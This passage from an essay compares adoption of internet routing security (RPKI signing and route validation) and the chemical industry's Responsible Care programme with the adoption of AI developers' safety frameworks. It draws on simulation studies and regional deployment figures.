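The other 29% did not answer. Under the most popular policy, a network that has adopted path validation will still drop a secure route for a false one that looks shorter or cheaper. An AI developer does something similar if it runs a dangerous-capability test and then releases the model on schedule whatever the result.

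The simulations also contradict the advice to start with the largest firms. Lychev and colleagues secured all 13 of the networks at the top of the internet and the small networks that depend on them, together a fifth of the total. Unless operators put security first when choosing routes, this raised the share of networks on genuine routes by less than 0.2 percentage points. Most networks pay a provider to reach those 13, so they prefer a false route that is free. Securing the 13 largest networks one level down raised the share by about 1 point. Adoption could occasionally harm a network that had not adopted, because its provider switched to a longer secure route and a false route became the shortest available. Benefits to non-adopters were more common.

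An earlier proposal relied on profit to get path validation started. Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, pointed out that the security benefits begin only after many networks have adopted, so they looked to another incentive, the extra traffic that a provider could carry for paying customers if its routes were secure. According to a reply defending the work, titled *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, about ten early adopters are needed to convert most of the internet. Bush (2011), in a criticism with the same title, objected that the simulation assumed business relationships that many real networks do not follow. A precise map of links was therefore not enough to determine how firms would respond to one another.

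Adoption has differed greatly between the parts of the practice. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that signed records first covered a majority of routes in IPv4, the older and still widely used address system, on 1 May 2024. By early 2026, 60.3% of those routes had valid records, according to Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update*. Fewer networks check the records. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, found protection against false announcements at only 26.6% of its measuring points worldwide. A newer way of checking paths, in which a network publishes a list of its approved providers, had reached about 0.5% of networks, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). That figure is low partly because registries had only recently made the method available.

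Signing and checking do not always go together. Of the five world regions, North America had the lowest share of signed IPv4 routes (52.5%) but the highest share of measuring points with checking (61.3%). A single measure of adoption would not show this difference, just as a count of published frameworks does not show which developers run the tests.

Some of the growth also had little to do with neighbours. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the share of China's routes covered by signed records rose from 4% to 81% in under a year. That jump looks more like a coordinated decision than gradual copying. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) calculates that action by ten organisations could raise worldwide coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for the newer system, IPv6. Even in an industry with tens of thousands of firms and clearly defined links, a few decisions can matter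 more than the pattern of connections.

### Which case is closer to AI safety?

Most AI safety practices resemble Responsible Care more than secure routing. Developers largely set their own targets and judge their own compliance, and a published framework can improve a company's reputation even if its conduct does not change. A router can check a signed record automatically, but no similar check can show whether a developer tested its model thoroughly enough. Shared incident reports and warnings about jailbreaks are closer to secure routing, because their value depends on which other firms take part.

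The comparison with Responsible Care may be too harsh on the early adopters of AI frameworks. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, the five companies that had published frameworks were also the only ones that reported tests for biological and chemical weapons. Adopters were therefore doing at least some relevant safety work, whereas the chemical programme attracted heavier polluters. But King and Lenox measured how fast firms improved, and knowing which companies reported tests at one point in time is not enough to tell whether adopting a framework caused any improvement.

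Researchers could make that comparison for chemical companies because the law required both members and non-members to report the chemicals they released. There is no equivalent record for AI developers, with and without safety frameworks, that covers dangerous-capability tests, safeguard failures and delayed model releases.
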